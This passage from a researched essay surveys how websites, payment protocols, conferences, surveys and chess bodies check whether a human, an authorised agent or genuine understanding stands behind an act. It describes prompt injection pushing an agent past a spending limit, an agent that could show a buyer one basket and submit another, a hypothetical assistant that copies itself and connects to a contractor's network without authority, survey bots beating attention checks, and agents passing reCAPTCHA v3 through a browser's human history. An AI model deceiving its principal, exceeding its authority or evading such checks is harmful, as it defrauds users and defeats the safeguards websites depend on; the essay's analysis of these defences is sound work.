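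### Privacy, exclusion and the power of issuers

Regulators have objected mainly to how World enrols people. Torpey lists several of their orders. Hong Kong's privacy commissioner told World to stop scanning in May 2024, calling its collection of face and iris images "unnecessary and excessive". A year later, Kenya's High Court ordered World to delete the data it had collected there because it had obtained consent by handing out its cryptocurrency. The Philippine privacy commission issued a cease-and-desist order on similar grounds in October 2025. *The Orb's Eye*, published by INSS, a research institute of the US National Defense University, raises a security concern, saying the system could be a critical vulnerability if an adversary controlled it.

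World's chief product officer, Tiago Sada, replies that people don't have to give their photos to anyone at the company, and he points to its open-source code. His reply addresses the worry about storage but not about consent, since a person who needs the money may agree to a scan no matter where the pictures are stored.

Adler and colleagues reply that a credential need not involve biometrics. An issuer that relies on identity documents can record that a document has been used without recording which credential its owner received. But when someone loses a phone, the issuer doesn't know which credential to cancel. Short validity periods reduce the damage.

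Using a credential can also reveal information about its user. Green's second post explains that when a browser fetches a token in the middle of a visit, the issuer and the website can compare timestamps and perhaps match the token request to the visit. The risk is greater where one company plays both roles, as Cloudflare does, although its heavy traffic makes matching harder. Porcelli's browser fetches tokens in advance to reduce this risk. A person's network address still links their visits unless they use an anonymity network such as Tor.

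Any root of trust leaves some people out. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official identity document. The Clear Human Web excludes people who live outside the EU and anyone without a device that can run the wallet. *PACT: The Open Web Doesn't Need Another Trust Oligopoly* (2026), a blog post written the day after Cloudflare's announcement, predicts that PACT would shut out Tor users, security researchers, web archives and less common browsers because they have no relationship with an issuer.

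Mozilla answers that a visitor without an endorsement could still solve a CAPTCHA or open an account, and so would be no worse off than today. Porcelli would let websites admit search engines and archives that sign their requests. Adler and colleagues suggest making credentials optional and accepting several kinds, and they think some people without a digital identity might find a personhood credential easier to get. However, Mozilla itself describes CAPTCHAs as ineffective against bots, and any route that stays open to excluded people also stays open to programs. A website could give everyone who takes that route a smaller allowance, but the excluded people would then get worse service.

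Issuers also gain power over everyone who depends on them. A hostile government could deny credentials to dissidents. In Porcelli's design, a state can cut off someone's next supply of tokens by revoking their identity data, although the tokens they already hold work until the epoch ends. According to the blog post on PACT, people will farm tokens, and the remedy would be to make devices prove that they run approved software, which would give control to the device makers.

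Mozilla opposes such device checks for the same reason. It points out that each website would choose its own Moderator and each Moderator would choose its own Anchors, so a newcomer could join without a dominant company's permission. It concedes that websites might still trust only a few familiar names, since they can't see which Anchor vouched for an abusive visitor. To address this, it proposes compiling statistics on each Anchor without exposing individual users.

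Adler and colleagues also want many issuers, so that people who distrust one can go to another. But every issuer a website accepts adds to the sum in Porcelli's bound. With three issuers, the 18 million comments of 2017 would have required 6 million people instead of 18 million. Adler and colleagues accept this because three accounts per person do far less damage than a hundred. A website can also limit the extra accounts by choosing issuers with few members in common. If it accepts credentials from two states that each require residence, the formula allows two accounts per person, but few people could qualify for both.

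## The view that a check should tie each act to an accountable person

A personhood token doesn't show a website who its holder is or what a program carrying it has been sent to do. Supporters of authenticated delegation want a check to establish who sent a program and for what purpose. They think a website should find out who authorised each act and who is accountable for it. In their view, checking whether a visitor is a human or a machine is no longer the right test, since people may lawfully send a program to book a flight, and a fraudster may use the site without one.

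An agent's principal is the person or organisation that answers for it. Delegation means authorising a program to act on one's behalf, within stated limits. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) say an outsider should be able to verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that this person has permitted the action.

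In one of their examples, a doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with the doctor's credentials. The portal treats the agent as a doctor and gives it access to every record, including a video it cannot watch because it handles only text. The agent suggests a diagnosis without the video, and the doctor overlooks its routine warning that it did not use all the information. Testing for a human at login would not have helped, because the doctor could have passed the test and then handed the session over to the agent.

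Banks have a similar problem. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that some have begun to block other companies' agents from customer accounts because they cannot tell what the customer authorised.

### One flight and three credentials

South and colleagues build on OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect. These standards let people log in to one website with an account from another, or let a calendar app read an airline itinerary. Suppose a traveller wants her AI agent to buy a plane ticket for no more than $500.

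1. She logs in to an identity provider such as Google, which issues a **user ID token**. This is the same signed statement about her that websites already accept at login.
2. She registers the agent with the provider. An **agent-ID token** identifies the program and can describe its limitations, such as being unable to process video.
3. She signs a **delegation token**. It contains a hash of each of the other two tokens, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the original changes, so nobody can attach the permission to another person or program. It also states the limits: one ticket, from one booking site, for up to $500, by Friday.
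4. The agent finds a flight for $430 and presents its credentials to the booking site. The site checks that the signatures are genuine, that the traveller has not withdrawn her permission, and that the purchase is within the limits.
5. The site charges a card that she stored there earlier, so the agent never handles the card number.

She could instead have typed her card number into a chat window and told the agent to stick to the budget. But then the limit would hold only as long as the model followed it, and text on a malicious web page might cause the model to exceed it. With a delegation token, the booking site's ordinary software enforces the limit.

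This works best for limits that a computer can check exactly, such as a sum of money or a list of folders. People usually describe tasks more loosely, so South and colleagues suggest that a language model turn the user's instructions into exact rules, which the user reviews before signing. They concede that users may miss subtle mistakes in the translation.

### Passing authority from one agent to another

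The traveller's agent might give part of the job to another program. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *AI Identity*, state the rule for such handovers, which is that each one may narrow the set of permitted actions but never widen it. If A₀ is the set of actions the traveller allowed and Aᵢ is the set that the i-th agent in the chain may take, then

A₀ ⊇ A₁ ⊇ A₂ ⊇ … ⊇ Aₙ.

An agent that may spend up to $500 on one site can let a helper spend $400 there, but it can't let the helper spend $600 or spend anything on other sites. To check this, the site has to follow the signatures back to the traveller and compare the limits at every step.

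The rule limits each agent's spending but not the total. The traveller's agent could let ten helpers spend $500 each, and every handover would satisfy the formula. Limiting the total requires a shared record of what the agents have already spent. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a related weakness in ordinary payments, where two simultaneous requests are checked against the same balance and both go through. In the paper's design, the system sets the money aside before it authorises a payment, so a later request can draw only on what is left. The authors are executives of ChainIT, which sells the product they describe, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the product.

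Websites can rarely check a chain of handovers. Otsuka and colleagues reviewed about 80 sources and in April 2026 found no deployed standard for verifying more than one handover. OAuth 2.0 handles a single handover well. In *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration*, Saavedra Martinez (2026) proposes signed grants that a website would verify link by link, but this is only a proposed design.

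Many organisations haven't reached the stage where chains matter. According to figures that Otsuka and colleagues cite, only 21.9% treat agents as having their own identities, while 45.6% use shared keys for them. A signature from a shared key could have come from anyone who holds it.

In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a man who taps "Yes" when an assistant offers to speed up his home internet. The assistant makes seventeen copies of itself, which consult agents from several other companies. Three months later the FBI comes to his door because his network has been piggybacking on a defence contractor's. The logs show that an agent with a particular build number authorised the connection, but nobody admits to running it, and some of the other agents no longer exist. Although the man's tap started the process, no one can show who authorised the step that broke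 the law.

### Signing the exact purchase

A delegation token grants permission in advance, so time passes between the test and the act. Payment protocols can close that gap by having the person sign the purchase itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) does this when the buyer is present.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* sets out the steps. The agent fills a basket, and the merchant signs a description of it, including the price. The buyer then sees that description on a "trusted surface", a screen run by ordinary software with no language model involved. Without this rule, an agent could show the buyer one basket and submit another. If the buyer approves, the signature covers a hash of the merchant's description:

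h = H(checkout).

The merchant computes the hash again from its own copy and refuses the order if the hashes differ. Changing the seat or raising the price by a cent would produce a different hash, so the signature is valid only for this basket. The buyer signs two documents, which AP2 calls mandates, and both contain the hash. One shows the merchant what the buyer agreed to buy, and the other shows the payment companies that they may pay for it.

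Such a signature would also have made the fraud at the jeweller's much harder. Anna's card answered a challenge that contained nothing about jewels. If the card had its own screen and signed only what the screen displayed, Anna would have seen that she was being asked to pay for a necklace when she meant to buy something else. The accomplices could still have relayed the request, but they would have needed her to approve the necklace.

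Buyers are not always present to approve the basket. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the examples of buying shoes when the price drops below $100 and buying two concert tickets near the stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they go on sale. In such cases, the agent repeats back what it has understood, and the buyer confirms it, perhaps with a fingerprint. The buyer signs an "open" mandate containing the conditions and the agent's public key, so that no other program can use it. When the agent finds something suitable, it uses its own key to sign a "closed" mandate for that basket. The merchant checks the basket against the conditions and can ask the buyer to return if it isn't sure it can meet them.

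In that mode the buyer has signed a description of acceptable purchases, and the looser the description, the less the check shows about whether the buyer approved the actual purchase. A $99 pair of shoes in the wrong size satisfies "below $100" if nobody specified a size. AP2 requires a precise procedure for evaluating each type of condition, so a merchant could check a price or a row number, but someone has to turn "near the stage" into row numbers first. To limit the damage, the specification also recommends that an open mandate expire as soon as the task allows, and it forbids an agent to present another one until the merchant or payment company has rejected the last.

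Blackburn and colleagues combine the two modes. Their agent can pay by itself within set limits, but a person must approve the exact transaction after a biometric check if the payee is new, the destination has changed or the sum is larger. They note that the underlying problem is older than AI, since two managers can approve a batch of payments on a screen that doesn't match the file the bank receives.

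AP2 has had little use so far. Lumar (2026), a vendor that tracks such protocols, listed early pilots in July but no verified production deployment by a third party. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that develops login standards, took AP2 and a similar design from Mastercard as starting points for standards on how agents log in and pay.

### Identifying the program, or showing that someone is behind it

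Some newer systems supply only part of what South and colleagues ask for. Web Bot Auth, for example, identifies the program. Many websites now recognise a bot by the name it sends with each request, which any other bot can copy. Under the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), a draft standard that a working group adopted in September, the program instead signs each request with a secret key. The website looks up the matching public key in a directory, so its operator can be confident which program sent the request.

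The signature does not identify the program's user. Suppose a company runs a shopping agent for a million customers, and one of them uses it to buy up concert tickets for resale. That customer's requests would carry the company's signature, like everyone else's. The website could complain to the company or block it, which gives the company a reason to police its customers, but the website couldn't find the reseller on its own.

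World supplies a different part with AgentKit, a toolkit it launched in March 2026. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, people enrolled with World can delegate proof that they are human to a program, which World calls a "human-backed agent". Snow (2026) remarked in *Sam Altman's human verification company is now building for AI agents* that a company founded on protecting people from bots "is now helping bots borrow a person's humanity".

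World demonstrated the system by offering 500 hats that only agents of enrolled people could buy, with a limit of one per person. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that all 500 went and that creating extra agents didn't entitle anyone to extra hats. The sale is evidence that a limit per person can still hold when people buy through agents, at least in a promotion where cheating would have gained little. World says it wants AgentKit to become the accountability layer for purchases by software, but the sale is not evidence of accountability, because a shop that knows only that some unique person is behind an agent can exclude that person from the next sale but can't bill them.

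In October 2026 World began offering these tools to banks. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, describes them as combining liveness checks, cryptographic credentials and agent verification. According to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman's World Debuts ID Verification for AI Agents* (2026), they are meant to help businesses determine whether an agent represents an actual person. A bank already knows its customers' names, so it could add the missing identity from its own records. But it would still need something like a mandate to know that the customer had agreed to a particular transfer.

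### What a genuine signature leaves open

A signature shows that someone authorised an act, but not that they understood it, and even the most elaborate systems don't solve this problem. Blycha and colleagues propose one such system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). It would register every AI agent to an identified person or company and attach machine-readable legal documents that define what the agent may do. Software would compare each action with those documents, then allow it, refuse it or refer it to the responsible person. If an action is referred, the person would approve an exact description of it, and the system would carry out only the action described.

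AULA thus ties an approval to an act about as tightly as AP2 does. But the paper acknowledges that AULA does not prevent someone from giving an approval without evaluation, and that such an approval is merely "recorded and attributable to the person who gave it". It adds that the law treats anyone who signs a document the same way.

That is a reasonable answer if the aim is to decide who pays afterwards. People who know they will be liable may also read more carefully. It is much less useful where the harm is irreversible, as when a doctor approves a dangerous treatment plan without reading it. Asking for approval more often may not help, since South and colleagues warn that users can develop "prompt fatigue" and grant permissions without a proper review.

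A principal can also be deceived. A caller might claim to be from a customer's bank and persuade her to have an agent move her savings to a "safe" account. She logs in as herself, reads the correct amount and account number on a trusted surface, and signs. The hash matches because she and the bank see the same transaction. But she doesn't know who owns the account, and the signed record names her as the person who authorised the theft.

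The attack is even simpler when the principal is willing. A person can sign whatever an attacker asks for, much as Anna answered the border officer's questions for someone else. The check would correctly find that the person authorised the act, so the only protection it could still offer is whatever consequences that person faces afterwards.

### When nobody can be made to answer

Liability for an agent's act depends on the law, and payment protocols largely don't settle it. AP2's documentation leaves open whether the user, the agent's developer, the merchant, the card issuer or the payment processor should be liable for a mistaken purchase. The protocol is meant to give payment networks evidence for deciding this. Otsuka and colleagues found that no jurisdiction had a liability framework for autonomous agents.

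Existing law covers some cases. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be liable for an act it never authorized if an outsider reasonably believed that its agent was allowed to do it. South and colleagues think verifiable delegation would reduce the need for this doctrine, because outsiders could check the agent's authority instead of judging by appearances. They also discuss a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for wrong information from its chatbot. The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of the airline's service and that the airline was liable.

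But Air Canada was easy to find, could pay, and was subject to the tribunal's decision. If the person who signed has no money, or lives in a country whose courts won't cooperate, the victim knows who signed but can do little about it. Accountability deters people who have something to lose and expect to be caught, which describes most customers of a booking site but not an intelligence service placing workers in foreign companies.

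Blycha and colleagues concede that a determined attacker can run agents outside their system. Members could refuse to deal with unregistered agents, so the protection would grow as more organisations joined. Simulations comparing the harm with and without AULA are still under way, so for now the claims about its benefits rest on its design.

Arbel and colleagues doubt that holding humans accountable would be enough even if the law could reach everyone. They call the link from an AI's action to a human principal "thin" identity and consider it essential. However, agents increasingly make decisions that no human reviews, and punishing an owner who couldn't have prevented a harm does little to prevent the next one. They propose companies that AIs run and humans own, with every official act carrying the company's digital certificate. An AI that needed the company's money for its goals would then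 have a reason to avoid fines. This relies on the considerable assumption that agents have stable goals and respond to incentives much as firms do. The more modest requirement that humans own the companies could work without that assumption.

### Traceability and anonymity

Tying every act to a person also makes it possible to track that person. South and colleagues acknowledge that, in their own design, an identity provider that handles someone's delegations could see which services her agents use and build a detailed profile of her. For the traveller, those services might include an airline, a clinic and a trade union.

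Some of this exposure is avoidable. The provider can give her a different pseudonym at each website, which stops the websites from matching their records of her, but the provider still has the full list. South and colleagues also describe credentials that an agent can present without involving a central provider each time, and that disclose only the facts a website needs. AP2 similarly limits what open mandates disclose, so a merchant sees only the conditions relevant to its sale.

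AULA keeps the principal's name out of its public registry. Anyone could look up an agent there and confirm that somebody is accountable for it, but the registrar would disclose the name only as local law provides, for example after a court order in a fraud case. Users are hidden from onlookers but still identifiable to the websites they deal with, because the agent tells the other party who its accountable principal is.

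A stricter design could keep the name from websites too and reveal it only after abuse, so that a victim could still find out whom to sue. That would protect people from websites but not from the registrar or the state. In the Clear Human Web, the design described earlier for EU identity wallets, no one is supposed to be able to work out from the protocol who visited a website. If a registrar holds the names, only the law and the registrar's security prevent someone from identifying visitors. A government that treats criticism as abuse could use the same procedure to identify its critics. Dividing the registrar's power among several independent bodies would make this harder, but any arrangement that can reveal a principal after abuse could also be used when no abuse has occurred.

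How much this matters depends on the act. A bank transfer already carries the customer's name, so linking an agent to its principal takes away little privacy and gives the bank evidence it now lacks. Reading a newspaper or posting an opinion normally requires no name, and a website that only wants to keep one person from posing as thousands can set a limit per person.

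## The view that a check should judge the work itself

A named principal can sign for bad work as easily as for good work. Some people therefore want checks to ignore who or what did the work and test the property that matters, such as whether a proof is correct or whether an author understands a paper. If the test really measures that property, a human-AI hybrid gains nothing by having one member take it for another.

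The simplest such check is to read the work and reject it if it is bad. Munger (2026), in *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, says that within two months three reputable journals asked him to review papers that were largely or substantially AI-generated. Each journal required authors to disclose their use of AI, and each disclosure was missing or incomplete. When he told the editors, they said they would not act on it. Munger recognised the papers by their prose, so the evidence is one reader's judgement, but it illustrates that disclosure rules are weak because they depend on the honesty of the people they are meant to catch.

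However, good work no longer shows that its author understands it. Feige (2026) observes in *A track system for handling submissions to competitive TCS conferences* that AI tools increasingly produce, almost entirely by themselves, work as good as the papers at major theoretical computer science conferences. A reviewer might find no fault with such a paper even if its author could not explain it.

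### STOC's explanation rule

The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in that field, has decided to test for both. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the conference exists to select the best papers and to let researchers learn from each other. It also says that talks are of little use if speakers cannot answer basic questions.

STOC's *Call for Papers* for 2027 allows authors to use language models if they disclose any substantial use. Every listed author must be human and is responsible for the paper. Each submission needs a 20-to-30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the author must be visible and should cover the problem, the results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main technical difficulties. Authors may use AI to help prepare the slides or edit the recording, but not to give the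 talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

Reviewers still judge correctness and importance from the paper. The video adds evidence that one author can explain it coherently. It doesn't show whether the other authors can, or who had the ideas. An author who got a proof from a model and then spent a month learning it could pass honestly and be the kind of speaker STOC wants.

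A well-coached author could pass without learning the proof. Nobody interrupts a recording, so the author could rehearse an explanation written by a model and record it again after every stumble. In *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Lance Fortnow thinks a script would probably be easy to spot and that generating a video of an author would cost too much for now. But non-native English speakers may have honest reasons to read from a script, and Fortnow worries that judging papers by their videos would hurt them.

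STOC is worried about authors who cannot answer questions, but the video contains no questions. A live talk comes closer to testing whether they can. In *How Will We Judge?*, Fortnow (2026) quotes advice from a group of theory faculty that hiring departments should consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test the candidate's understanding of them. They suggest, for example, a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a board and takes questions. A department can do this for a few finalists, but STOC lists 1,665 submissions.

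### Questioning the authors

*AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), questioned authors directly in August 2026. He chose ten submissions that were about to be rejected without review and invited their authors to talk. Authors from seven papers met him, and those from three could not answer basic questions, such as what a symbol stood for or which part of the paper supported a claim in the abstract. Shah rejected all ten submissions. Because they were already headed for rejection, the result is weak evidence of how common the problem is among submissions in general.

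TMLR's *Towards More Ambitious and Responsible Research* (2026) announces that from January 2027 some authors will have to take an automated interview before their submissions receive full review. A system called greCAPTCHA, which Shah helped to design, will conduct the interviews. As Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues (2026) explain in *greCAPTCHA*, a language model reads the paper and the author's statement of what they contributed, then writes questions. It might ask why the author chose a method, if the paper doesn't say, or under what conditions the main finding would fail. The author answers under supervision, and a model grades the answers.

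The researchers tested 31 people, each on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar paper they had received the day before. Each test had eight questions and lasted 15 minutes. The average score was 49.7 out of 100 on people's own papers and 27.2 on unfamiliar ones. If you picked one test of each kind at random, the own-paper test would have the higher score about 90% of the time. The multiple-choice questions distinguished between the two kinds of test only slightly better than chance, because participants could search the paper for the answers. Excluding those questions raised the 90% figure to 93%.

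The prototype still makes too many mistakes to decide cases alone. At best, it mistook around 20% of genuine authors for non-authors. Suppose 1,000 authors take the test and 100 of them don't understand their papers. At that rate, the test would wrongly flag 180 of the other 900, so even if it caught all 100, almost two-thirds of the people it flagged would be genuine. Some errors came from rigid grading. One participant lost marks for describing something they had invented, and protested, "I made this myself!" Three others got questions that only a co-author could have answered. Payan and colleagues say a failed test should not by itself count as proof of a violation.

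The evidence on coaching is mixed. One participant had an AI explain the unfamiliar paper beforehand and scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6 on an unfamiliar paper close to their research area, almost the same as the 53.1 they scored on their own paper. Participants didn't know what the test was for and had little reason to study. Someone with a publication at stake might study for a week, so the test would probably separate authors from well-coached impostors less clearly than in the experiment.

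Supporters of the view can accept that, if the questions are varied enough, the surest way to pass is to learn the paper thoroughly, and that an author who has done so can take responsibility for it. But passing doesn't show that the author checked the results, and Payan and colleagues point out that a knowledgeable author can still fabricate data.

### Surveys, where the origin is the point

A proof is equally valid whether a person or a model found it, but an answer to an opinion survey is useful only if it is the respondent's own, so a researcher cannot judge it by its quality. A model can write a thoughtful paragraph about immigration, and nothing in it will show that the person who submitted it disagrees.

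Researchers have long used attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, to remove careless respondents and simple bots. In a 2025 PNAS paper, *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research*, the political scientist Sean Westwood tested whether these checks still work. He built a synthetic respondent, a program that adopted a persona with a given age, education and so on, and remembered its earlier answers to stay consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. He also calculated that 10 to 52 such responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 US election.

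Companies that supply survey participants can respond by verifying that their members are real people. Prolific's *What is the 100% Human Guarantee?* lists bank-grade identity verification, more than 110 screening checks and real-time bot detection. Prolific refunds researchers double the cost of any submission that its bot checks flag as non-human. These measures target programs like Westwood's that answer on their own. They are much less useful against a verified member who reads the question and pastes in a model's answer, because that member is a real person with a genuine account.

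This appears to be common. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025), Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed people recruited through a popular online research platform, and 34% said they had used language models to help answer open-ended survey questions. The figure is self-reported, and "help" could mean anything from correcting grammar to writing the whole answer. The researchers also compared model-written answers with human ones collected before ChatGPT existed, and found that the model-written answers were more alike and more positive, especially about social groups. Pasted answers could therefore hide the disagreements that a survey is meant to measure.

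### Keystrokes as evidence of authorship

A survey company or a school could record how people type their answers. Pasted text appears all at once, whereas people who are composing usually pause, delete words and go back to change earlier sentences. This makes pasting easy to detect from a keystroke record.

Copying by hand is harder to detect. Someone who types out a model's answer from another screen produces real human keystrokes, with the small irregularities that a detector might look for. The timing is evidence that a person typed the text, but not that they composed it. This check has the same weakness as Anna's card, since the answer comes from a genuine source that is not the one the verifier cares about.

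The verifier can learn more from the pattern of revisions, because people who copy have less reason to rewrite. But fluent writers and people typing up handwritten notes may also revise very little, and a copyist who knows about the check can make changes while typing. Keystroke records are therefore more useful for supporting an honest writer, when they show an argument developing over several hours, than for proving that someone cheated. Follow-up questions would also help with an essay, because the writer should be able to defend it. They would help less with a survey, because respondents can defend opinions they don't hold.

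### How many games it takes to catch a chess cheat

When a single piece of work proves little, a check can look at conduct over time. In chess, for example, programs called engines play far better than any person, and a player who secretly consults one is a composite. No single move reveals this, because strong players often find the engine's move themselves. Analysts therefore compare how often a player's moves match the engine's first choice with the rate expected at that player's level. The result is only a statistical estimate, like the risk scores that websites compute from browser behaviour.

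Suppose a player makes 40 moves a game, normally matches the engine on 55% of them, and takes two moves a game from the engine. The player would have found each of those moves anyway 55% of the time, so the help adds 2 × 0.45 = 0.9 matches a game on average. That raises the match rate by

Δ = 0.9 / 40 = 2.25 percentage points.

Chance alone causes much larger swings. If each move is independent, the standard deviation of the match rate in a single game is

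σ = √(0.55 × 0.45 / 40) ≈ 7.9 percentage points.

Averaging over n games divides σ by √n. For the expected increase to reach z standard deviations, the analyst needs

n = (z × σ / Δ)²

games. At two standard deviations, this comes to about 49.

Even then the evidence is weak. About 2.3% of honest players would exceed the threshold by luck, and the cheat would fall below it about half the time, because luck can also lower a match rate. A threshold of five standard deviations would almost eliminate false accusations but would require about 306 games. If the player took only one move a game from the engine, even the lower threshold would require about 196 games.

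The calculation also assumes that the analyst knows the player's natural match rate exactly. If an honest player improves enough to raise their match rate by 2.25 points, the analyst cannot distinguish them from the cheat, even with more games. But players who cheat only occasionally will probably do so in difficult positions. If the player would have found the engine's move only 20% of the time in those positions, the two moves would raise the match rate by 4 points, and about 16 games would be enough. Analysts can improve their chances further by concentrating on such positions.

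The help can be a hint that doesn't name a move. Magnus Carlsen, then world champion, said in 2021 that he would be almost invincible if he were told once or twice in a match that a position offered a winning chance. A player who gets such a hint still has to find the move, so an analyst may have very little to measure.

A cheater can also abandon an account before the evidence builds up and open a new one with no record. Judging conduct therefore works better alongside a limit on how many accounts each person can have.

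### When the harm comes first

By the time an analyst has 49 games, the cheat has already benefited from all of them. A chess federation can correct the results and demand the prize money back, but many kinds of harm cannot be reversed in this way. A fraudster may need only one bank transfer to empty an account, and that transfer may be the first unusual activity the bank sees.

A conference avoids this problem by judging papers before it accepts them, but judging takes reviewers' time, and AI has made papers much less work to produce than to review. STOC reports that ICLR, a machine learning conference, received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before. STOC limits each author to five submissions so that its committee has time to discuss the papers properly, but the limit doesn't test the quality of anyone's work.

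In other cases the harm comes from who has access, not from the work itself. The North Korean who worked through Amazon's laptop might have been an excellent systems administrator, but Amazon would still have given a stranger with a false identity access to its systems. A review of his work could have been favorable and missed this.

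## Can the human answer or the human history be bought?

Websites usually have to decide whether to admit a visitor before they have any work to judge, and many do so by checking for signs of a human. A puzzle requires an answer that a person can give on the spot. A risk score such as reCAPTCHA v3 relies instead on traces that a person has left over time, like a long-used account. How much protection either check gives depends on how much an attacker has to pay for the answer or the history.

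### The market in answers

Motoyama and colleagues measured the price of CAPTCHA answers in 2009 and 2010 by both buying and selling them. As buyers, they sent a CAPTCHA to eight solver services every five minutes for up to four and a half months. They had no answer key, so they treated the services' most common answer as correct. They checked about 1,000 puzzles by hand and found that this method had failed for roughly 8% of them.

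The researchers also signed up as workers at two sites where solver services recruit. To avoid solving puzzles for attackers, they resubmitted each puzzle to the same service as paying customers, so that the service's other workers solved it, as they would have anyway.

The services charged $1 to $20 per thousand answers. Seven of the eight were right 86% to 89% of the time, and the median answer took 14 seconds. Workers received 50 cents to $1 per thousand, which is 15 to 30 cents an hour at 12 seconds per puzzle. To find out where the workers lived, the researchers sent puzzles that read "Enter the current time" in 14 languages. Of the replies that gave a recognisable time, 78% matched the time zone of China.

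Software was more expensive than human workers then. Motoyama and colleagues estimated that a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles would need about 65 million attempts to become cheaper than paying workers 50 cents per thousand puzzles, and websites usually changed their puzzles long before that.

The researchers concluded that a CAPTCHA is better understood as a cost to attackers than as a barrier. Suppose a spammer earns $0.00001 per message and pays $1 per thousand CAPTCHA answers. Each new email account costs a tenth of a cent, which the spammer recovers after 100 messages. If the email provider closes the account after 50, the spammer loses money. The revenue figure came from a single study of a different kind of spam, so the example only illustrates the reasoning. On this view, a website can use a cheap puzzle to deter the least profitable attackers and save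 its expensive defences for accounts that are close to breaking even.

In *C-FRAME*, Nguyen, Subramani and colleagues studied what customers do with the answers. In 2023 they ran four worker accounts at two solver services for 92 days. The services' software had to show each worker which website a puzzle protected, so the researchers could record the target. They then altered each task so that it failed, and neither service banned them.

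They recorded 425,257 requests aimed at 1,417 websites. About 60% concerned Twitter, where most customers were trying to create bot accounts. Customers targeting other sites wanted Taylor Swift tickets in Brazil, appointments through a Spanish visa site in China, or data from the government websites of 20 US states. The count covers only the requests that reached four accounts, so the whole market must be larger.

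By then most CAPTCHAs also examined how visitors behaved, but the price was still $1 to $4 per thousand. Behaviour checks had not raised it much because the behaviour they examined came from a real person. The worker's browser contacts the CAPTCHA provider directly and receives a short-lived code showing that the visit passed, which the solver service then sends to its customer. Moving puzzles like the ones Mohamed and colleagues tested don't prevent this, because the worker plays the live game rather than working from an outdated picture of it.

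*ThermoCAPTCHA* (2026) attributes the problem to codes not being tied to the browser that received them, and proposes codes that resist resale. This would stop a customer from using a code obtained in another browser, but it wouldn't stop a program that works inside the browser that received the code.

### Seven services against four defences

In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough recent test. They built login pages protected by four common systems and left them online for more than eight months so that the systems would receive ordinary traffic. They then bought codes from seven solver services, which charged between $0.10 and $5.00 per thousand, and ran 100 trials for each service and type of page. A code counted only if the provider's own verification accepted it. For reCAPTCHA v3, it also had to score above the default threshold of 0.5.

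| Defence | Services that offered it | Codes accepted |
|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA v2 | 7 of 7 | 100% |
| Turnstile | 6 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, easy | 2 of 7 | 100% |
| hCaptcha, hard | 2 of 7 | 58% and 100% |
| reCAPTCHA v3 | 7 of 7 | 0% to 63%, 23% on average |

The results for hCaptcha partly support the company's argument that good puzzles raise costs. Only two services would attempt its puzzles, and the hard ones typically took about a minute and a half. But those two services charged no more than $3 per thousand.

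reCAPTCHA v3 did much better than the puzzles, and Ousat and colleagues think they know why. A code produced on a solver service's own machines carries little of the history that the score depends on. Three of the seven services never produced a code that passed.

The 23% average overstates the strength of this defence, because a buyer can choose the best service. The most successful service charged $1.80 to $3.00 per thousand codes, and 63% of its codes passed. If customers also pay for codes that score too low, a thousand passing codes cost $2.86 to $4.76, which is the price divided by the success rate. The cheapest service charged as little as $0.10 per thousand, but none of its reCAPTCHA v3 codes passed.

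An attack is still profitable if each admitted visit is worth more than the price of an accepted pass plus the attacker's other costs. Here a pass costs at most about half a cent. The spammer in the earlier example would need 476 messages per account to break even, instead of 100. That increase would matter to a spammer but not to someone reselling concert tickets. Failed attempts can add to the cost if a website blocks the attacker's address because of them, and Motoyama and colleagues found that many forums did so after five to seven failures.

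### When the browser has a past

An AI agent works in its own browser, so it doesn't need to buy a code from someone else's browser. Ousat and colleagues therefore asked whether the agent could pass if its browser already had a history.

Four open-source agents each attempted the same login task in several browsers, 20 times per browser. In all but one browser, reCAPTCHA v3 gave every attempt a score of 0.1 and rejected it. The other browser was signed in to an account that a person had used for a long time. In that browser, each agent logged in on 18 to 20 of its 20 attempts, and the successful attempts scored between 0.7 and 1.0. The few failures happened because the agent didn't finish the login, not because reCAPTCHA rejected it.

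The agents and the task were the same throughout, and no person was present in either case, so the established history must have decided the verdict. A newly made account was not enough, which suggests that reCAPTCHA v3 was responding to the record of past use and not to the login. The experiment can't separate the effect of the account from that of the other traces of use stored in the same browser.

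Changing the language model did not change the verdict either. In a further test, the researchers combined two of the agents with four models and ran each pairing 100 times. The agents completed between 55% and 99% of the logins. Weaker models were more likely to get stuck on the form, but reCAPTCHA v3 gave every completed login a score of at least 0.9.

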